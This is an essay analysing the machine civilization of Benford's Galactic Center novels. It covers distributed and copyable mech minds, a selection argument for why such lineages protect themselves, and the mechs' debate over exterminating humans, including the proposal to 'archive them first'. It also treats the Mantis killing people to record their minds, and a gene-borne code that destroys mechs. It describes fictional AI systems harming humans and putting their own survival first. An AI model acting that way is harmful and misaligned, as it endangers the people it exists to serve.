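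A mind spread across several bodies loses only a small part of itself when one is destroyed, and the rest keeps running. Copying a mind allows it to be restarted even after it has been completely destroyed, but without whatever it learned since the last copy.

Distance must also affect how such minds think. In one of Benford's sketches, machines harvesting the clouds link up into an enormous antenna and relay a conversation across light-minutes without taking part in it. If a single mind were that large, signals would take minutes to cross it, so its parts would have to do much of their thinking separately. That may be one reason for the non-linear thought that West found in Benford's attempt to write from a mech's point of view.

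Benford reports that Marvin Minsky, in their conversations, regarded concern with mortality and individuality as a feature of biological creatures, unnecessary for intelligences that had never undergone natural selection. Benford asks why we would worry about a particular copy of ourselves if we could make copies indefinitely.

Benford's mechs have undergone Darwinian selection, which he argues in his essay is unavoidable for reproducing machines, so Minsky's view does not straightforwardly apply to them. It doesn't fit the behavior of the photovores, which flee from the metallovore and to which Benford gives mortal fears and "gigahertz cries of panic." The higher minds stay out of the furnace because "the wise and valuable run no risks."

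It helps to ask what natural selection would favor in a machine that can be copied. Suppose that a dangerous job is worth b to the machine's lineage, meaning all the copies of its design. The job has a probability p of destroying the copy that does it, and replacing that copy costs c. The lineage comes out ahead when

b > p × c

If copying takes few resources and backups are recent, c is small, and selection favors copies that take risks freely. Minsky would be right about those machines. But a photovore contains a lot of refined metal, which others will kill for, so c is large and running away makes sense. c could also be large for a higher mind with backups, if it needs rare hardware or has learned a lot since its last copy.

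Selection would act much more strongly on lineages than on individual copies. A design disappears if it lets its last copies perish or fails to protect the information needed to make more, so the designs that remain after a million years are those that protect themselves. They don't need to feel anything to do this, since a machine can defend its backups without dreading death. Minsky could be right about fear, and the mechs could still be extremely hard to wipe out.

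Natural selection works on populations, so it can't shape the civilization as a whole, which fills the galaxy and has no rivals. If the civilization acts to preserve itself, it probably does so because its higher minds planned it that way or because its strongest lineages find it useful. The Watchers look like the product of such a plan. A Watcher that sits above a frozen moon for a million years does little for itself, but it protects machines elsewhere. Without some interest in survival at one of these levels, the mechs would have no reason to fear organic technology.

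Mechs also compete with one another. On Snowglade, according to Brown, the Mantis shelters a human settlement, and in return the humans raid other mechs for supplies it needs. Brown describes the Mantis as a renegade that has rebelled against the collective consciousness of mech civilization. Rebellion and theft would make little sense if all mechs were one mind with no sense of individuality, so individuality seems to have returned in a form that isn't tied to a particular body. The Mantis can lose a body without much harm, but it apparently still distinguishes its own supplies from those of other mechs.

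### The other minds at the center

The mechs share the region with other powerful minds. *Re: Universal Schelling points* (Sandberg, 1997) sorts the inhabitants into several phyla. The main ones are the mechs, the organics, and electromagnetic beings based on the fields near the black hole. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, posted this summary to the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for people who hoped to improve human beings through technology.

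The thread was about Schelling points, places where strangers might choose to meet without having communicated. The center of the galaxy is an obvious candidate because anyone in the galaxy can find it. But Sandberg thought everyone in Benford's novels had come there for the energy. He had first credited the description to the novelist Greg Bear, and wrote the post partly to correct himself. He recommended the books for their strange life and physics.

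The Magnetic Mind belongs to the electromagnetic group. It speaks to Killeen out of a magnetic storm on Snowglade, tells him not to build another Citadel, and sends him to look for the *Argo*. Open Road Media's online listing for *Great Sky River* calls it "neither organic nor cybernetic nor living matter." Its substrate is thus close to that of the phase creatures, though no one mentions any mech ancestry. It helps the humans, so the lack of a biological body doesn't by itself explain the mechs' hostility.

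The Myriapodia also suggest that a partly mechanical body doesn't guarantee a particular character. Sandberg counts them as organics despite their machine parts, and they fight the mechs, but they aren't friendly to humans, whom they call Noughts. Quath is a "philosoph," a rare type given to reflection, and in Kleiner's summary she releases Killeen after realizing that he matters to the Magnetic Mind. Her colleague Beqqdahl is envious and selfish.

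In *Tides of Light*, an enormous organic creature called the Skysower lives on starlight, as the mechs do, and drops pods that the starving human families eat. Aliens called the Highers have more advanced technology than the mechs. According to Kirkus's review of *Sailing Bright Eternity*, they used the black hole's energy to crush space-time until it behaved like matter, creating the refuge that the *Argo* reaches.

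## How the mechs treat human beings

Most mechs ignore human beings. When Family Bishop runs through a factory complex early in *Great Sky River*, the machines working there pull in their arms and hunker down, and the Family ignores them in turn. But if the humans linger, these slow workers may call for something more dangerous.

Niven notes in his review that machines don't like wet worlds, so the mechs buried Snowglade's ice to dry the planet. Even this wasn't aimed at the humans. The work continues during the novel, and Brown recounts an episode in which a cloud of tiny mechs altering the climate endangers the Bishops, who are merely in the way. Niven adds that hunting humans is a low priority. The mech cities raid one another, and their security mechs are dangerous to anyone nearby.

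The mechs' indifference helps explain why any humans are still alive, but it can't fully explain how the mechs treat them. Six years before the novel opens, mechs broke into the Bishops' Citadel and killed almost everyone there. Later books refer explicitly to extermination. One mech, the Mantis, is fascinated by people.

### An argument among machines

The mechs show indifference, hostility and curiosity toward humans in a single conversation in *Furious Gulf*. As the *Argo* approaches the black hole, mech minds scattered across the galaxy debate what to do about the ship. One dismisses humans as debris, yet wants to finish killing them because mechs have already eradicated them almost everywhere and long-standing policy requires it. Another replies that the mechs should reconsider this old policy because humans were once important, they have proved strangely hard to wipe out, and the mechs'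 most reliable records suggest that they carry information harmful to mechs.

The mechs cannot learn what this information is because something in their deep programming blocks it. One speaker dismisses this as the sort of limit every mind has. Another finds it suspicious that the limit covers this particular information. When the advocate of extermination is asked whether they should lose the information too, it proposes to "archive them first." The others worry that even this might be risky, and that minds higher than their own will judge what they do. They decide to send hunters to locate the ship, and then to set a trap.

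The mechs disagree among themselves about how to treat human beings. Kirkus's 1994 review of *Furious Gulf* overstates their hostility when it calls them "determined to exterminate all organic life." In that novel, the starving crew of the *Argo* finds a green, snakelike creature with natural sails hunting blue balls at the edge of a gas cloud. Killeen and Toby infer that a whole food chain lives there, in the middle of mech territory. The mechs would probably have destroyed it if they wanted to kill everything organic. Their tolerance fits the Watchers' policy of attacking technology and leaving animals alone.

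The mechs' treatment of humans also varied by period. In *Sailing Bright Eternity*, Walmsley tells Toby about the age of the Chandeliers, the great space stations that humans built at the height of their power near the galactic center. Even then, mechs kept reducing the human population. There were a few interludes of cooperation, but humans were "tolerated at best." By Toby's time, mechs have slaughtered people all along his route, and he realizes that they are after him in particular. This strikes him as unusual, because mechs seldom put so much effort into killing humans. Hunting a few fugitives would normally waste energy, but it makes sense if the mechs now take the old records seriously and think one of the fugitives might be carrying a weapon.

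### Rats in the walls

Benford himself compares humans to vermin. They are "rats in the walls" in both *Tides of Light* and *Furious Gulf*, and in the last novel Walmsley answers Toby's pride in the Chandelier age by saying that its people were just "a higher class of rat." Reviewers have taken up the idea, including Stephen Case, who compares the survivors on Snowglade to the last few cockroaches after an infestation in his Goodreads review.

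In *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures*, a 2020 Centauri Dreams essay about how machines might search for other machines, Alex Tolley compares the humans in these novels to mice in a human world, and says the mechs try to get rid of them as we do with mice in our buildings. Tolley thinks real robots might also have little interest in biological latecomers who lived off what the robots had built.

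The mechs' motives for killing humans resemble a householder's for killing mice. A householder can poison mice without hating them, and may stop before killing the last one because it is so hard to find. The Bishops sleep in mech supply depots and eat organic paste intended for partly organic machines. They can live this way because hunting down every human would take the mechs more effort than the food is worth.

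Comparing humans to mice in a house overlooks their ability to learn to use mech technology. Killeen finds the way to a green region by reading the memory of a mech he has destroyed, and Walmsley reached the galactic center in a stolen mech starship. In the debate in *Furious Gulf*, only one side considers humans vermin, and the other side has the better argument. The comparison also doesn't fit the Mantis, which records the thoughts of the humans it kills.

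### The Mantis at work

When the Mantis first approaches the Family, Killeen's instruments show an object that looks large on one scan and small on the next. Then he notices a freshly cut rock face that wasn't there a moment earlier, and a hillside turns out to be a mirage. Fanny, the Family's captain, falls and barely manages to warn him not to believe what he sees.

The Mantis can hide from the Bishops because they perceive much of the world through electronics in their bodies, which they also need to survive on Snowglade. They hear radio messages as voices, and built-in detectors let them smell a nearby mech. The Mantis broadcasts signals that enter this system and remove it from what they perceive. It seems to get in by trying one combination after another. Jocelyn, another of the Bishops, suspects that it got into Fanny's system first because her equipment was old.

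Fanny is "suredead." In suredeath, as Niven describes it, the hunter scans a person's mind in one quick flash and destroys the nervous system in the process. The Family normally hopes to keep something of its dead, so it counts such a loss as worse than three or four ordinary deaths. Like the Mantis, the mechs that attacked the Citadel took "lives and selves."

The Mantis shelters a settlement of mud huts run by Hatchet, the captain of Family King. Hatchet has a truce with the Mantis, but according to Kirkus's 1987 review of *Great Sky River*, the Mantis has been controlling him and protects the settlement because it is curious about human psychology.

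The Mantis is an artist that uses people as its material. It calls them "the dreaming vertebrates" and says they are now quite rare. It makes grotesque works from the minds it has absorbed, and West describes its art as "still-living." The Mantis forces Hatchet to have sex with one of these works, a reconstruction of Fanny. In Kleiner's summary, Killeen shoots them both.

### The Mantis's side of the story

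The 1999 novella "A Hunger for the Infinite" returns to the Mantis during the long decline of human power. Human pilots reach the galactic center intending to destroy anything that matters to the mechs, though one character, Paris, has "something else on his mind," according to the summary at File 770. West particularly admired the parts told from a mech's point of view, in which the two sides struggle to communicate because mechs don't think linearly.

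In the debate in *Furious Gulf*, the mech speakers call themselves "I/You" and "We/You" because they treat the boundary between one mind and another as only a convention. One of them faults humans for still communicating "linearly." This makes the mechs' contempt easier to understand. To a mind that exchanges whole patterns of thought, a person producing one word after another might not seem to be thinking much.

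West says that the Mantis has a "driving need" to understand organic life. There is some evidence that such a mind treats people better than one that ignores them. The Mantis keeps a settlement alive and helps the Bishops recover their starship. In *Furious Gulf*, curiosity about what humans know is one of the few arguments the mechs have for delaying the extermination of humanity.

The Mantis wants a supply of humans but cares little about any particular one. Kirkus's reviewer explains that it is content to let the Bishops leave because enough people have chosen to stay that it can still select victims from among them. Its collecting can help preserve the species and still be terrible for each person it collects. The Mantis also tracks people down and herds them, whereas indifferent mechs leave them somewhere to hide.

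The mechs' curiosity may not protect humans for long, because "archive them first" implies that the killing can start once the recordings are good enough. Curiosity makes the mechs slower to wipe out humanity but more dangerous to the individuals they meet. The writer David Gullen, reviewing the novel on Goodreads, attributes the catastrophe to the machines' failure to understand organic life. Understanding might not help much, since a Mantis could know how much its victims minded and still not care.

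### Saved or stored?

In *Sailing Bright Eternity*, the Mantis kills Walmsley's friend Carlos with a pulse of energy to the spine. One of the Highers, the advanced aliens who sometimes help humans, arrives slightly too late. It explains that the Mantis was harvesting Carlos and that he is "saved."

Walmsley asks whether it means "stored." To mechanicals, the Higher replies, that is the same thing. "Not to us," says Walmsley.

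The Higher's answer makes sense for mechs, which can restart from copies, so the Mantis may sincerely believe that it rescues people. Humans store minds too, which makes Walmsley's reply harder to defend.

The Bishops carry their Aspects on chips in slots along the neck and upper spine. Toby's teacher, Isaac, is an Aspect, a "shrunken slice" of a man who died long ago. Killeen learns to run a starship from Ling, an Aspect who once commanded one. The Bishops also carry Faces, simpler recordings with narrower skills, such as Bud, who translates between humans and mechs. In his Los Angeles Times review, *If Homer Were to Write Science Fiction*, John Cramer compares the Aspects to the dead whom Odysseus summons with blood and wine. They have useful advice and are desperate for a taste of life.

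The clearest difference between the Family's recordings and the Mantis's is consent. In *Tides of Light*, the Family records a young crewwoman named Gianini a year before she dies. Recording is an established custom, so she presumably knew what it was for. The Mantis doesn't ask, and it kills people to record them. Still, agreeing to be recorded is not quite the same as agreeing to what follows, since Gianini's Aspect might sit unused for centuries.

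Suredeath appears to capture far more of a mind than the Family has preserved in Isaac, who is mostly old lore with some personality attached. If survival depended only on how much information was kept, the Mantis would offer a better form of it than the Family does. But a fuller recording could also be worse for the person in it, because more of them would be there to suffer.

Neither the Bishops' Aspects nor the Mantis's recordings control what happens to them. Killeen pushes Ling to the back of his mind when Ling irritates him, Toby cuts Isaac off halfway through Mozart's name, and the other Aspects clamor to be let out. Benford does not hide how uncomfortable this is. But the Bishops need their Aspects and regard them as ancestors, whereas the Mantis treats its recordings as material. The Mantis also takes what may be the only copy of a person, so once it has Fanny, her own people can't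 keep even part of her.

### Did Killeen destroy it?

Sources disagree about what happens to the Mantis at the end of *Great Sky River*. Kleiner writes that Killeen destroys it before leaving Snowglade. Cramer writes that the humans outwit it and "perhaps even" destroy it. Kirkus says that it lets the humans go.

The sequels settle most of this. In Kleiner's own summary, the Mantis reappears in *Furious Gulf*, where it shoots Quath, the Bishops' alien companion, and it is still alive for the final confrontation in *Sailing Bright Eternity*. Killeen probably destroyed one or more of its bodies, and the rest of its distributed mind survived. Cramer was writing in December 1987 and could not have known it would return.

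It is unclear whether the Bishops outwitted the Mantis by escaping or it outwitted them, because the Mantis set the *Argo*'s course. Two years into the voyage, Killeen knows this but not the reason. The Mantis might have sent the Bishops to a habitable planet as a kindness, or to somewhere that suited the mechs.

### Living on stolen machinery

People survive as long as they do largely by stealing from the mechs. The Bishops build their armor, missiles and artificial senses from mech parts. They have also voted to switch off their sex drives to save energy for running. Niven calls them "half mech themselves." Even the Chandeliers, which Toby reveres as the work of a golden age, combined technology from Earth with equipment captured from mechs.

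The Bishops no longer understand most of what they use. The instructions for the *Argo*'s sewage system are written for readers who know the Perfect Gas Law, the relation between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Nobody aboard does, and the pipes keep bursting. The Family has also shrunk, from 278 when the Mantis attacks to fewer than two hundred in *Tides of Light*, which is close to the minimum for a genetically healthy colony.

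Cramer thinks the machines' alienness finally saves the humans, because it leads the mechs to misjudge them. Killeen learned from his father that the thing about aliens is that they're alien. The mechs, though intelligent, overlook this when they judge humans. In *Furious Gulf* they are certain that humans are low-grade animals, yet puzzled that the animals won't die out.

Humans misread mechs too. In *Tides of Light*, an armed mech vessel follows the *Argo* for more than a week, and Killeen decides to attack first. Gianini reaches the vessel and finds that something has already wrecked its weapons, so it posed little threat. She dies when a surge of energy, possibly from a booby trap, burns out her suit.

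### The esty and the secret in the genes

The refuge near the black hole is called the esty, presumably from the initials of space-time. It is a maze of passages, or Lanes, and time runs very slowly in some of them. Walmsley has spent long periods in the slow ones, which helps explain how he is still alive to meet Toby. The esty's many folds and hiding places make it hard to search, which gives the humans time but not a way to win. Machines can still get in. The Mantis kills Carlos there, and Kirkus's review of *Sailing Bright Eternity* describes another machine, the Grey Mech, breaking in and blasting Walmsley and his family through a wormhole into the remote future.

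According to the same review, the Bishops' genes contain "infective computer codes" that destroy mechs by subjecting them to intense pleasure. The Highers prompt Walmsley to rediscover this. According to the publisher's synopsis, Killeen, Abraham and Toby each unknowingly carry a piece of the code, which would explain why the mechs hunt these three in particular.

Genes are a sensible place to hide such a weapon. DNA is a long sequence built from four chemical letters, so in principle it can encode a computer program as well as a protein. Parents can pass it on without understanding it, which is useful for people who have lost most of their libraries. The mechs' programming prevents them from learning what the humans carry, so they can't prepare a defense.

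A remark by the mechs in *Furious Gulf* may help explain how pleasure could kill a machine. They mention that their lower forms, such as the units that hunt humans, need "some reward structure." If a code gave such a machine a strong enough reward without the work, the machine might stop doing everything else, including repairing itself. An infective code could then pass to the next machine. The comparison of humans to vermin fits better here than anywhere else in the series, because rats have done people the most harm through the diseases they carried.

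The code probably doesn't kill every mech. In the far future, Walmsley finds mechs turning themselves into plasmas of electrons and positrons to survive the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will remain. The war with the Bishops ends in a personal showdown with the Mantis.

Some readers felt cheated by the solution. Steve King, a Goodreads reviewer, had liked the idea that humans were minor players, and objected that the Highers and the Old Ones, minds descended from clay, turn out to have arranged everything. Case similarly complained that *Great Sky River* spends half the book on a world that doesn't care about humans, then makes them special again when the Mantis appears. Both have a point, but the secret only partly restores human importance, because the Bishops matter to the mechs mainly for what someone put in their genes.

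### How alien are the machines?

Cramer admired *Great Sky River* for not describing alien intelligence in human terms. He also liked that the machines held "all the technological aces," so the usual technical fix could not save anyone. Kirkus's reviewer found the novel gripping but complained of the "disappointing triteness of the plot."

Kirkus and Cramer are mostly judging different things. Kirkus is right that a hunted band finding a buried starship and escaping is an old story. The novelty is in the mechs, especially the ones that ruin a planet without thinking about the people on it. The Mantis fits Cramer's view less well, because a cruel artist who collects his victims is a recognizably human villain. Eight years later, Benford also ended the war with a technical fix.

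Niven thought the Bishops had "veered too far from human" to be easy to identify with, although he thought their basic humanity gave the ending its power. Kirkus's reviewer found the people in *Furious Gulf* too familiar, because they live some 28,000 years from now but talk about clambakes and drink something called Koca-Koola.
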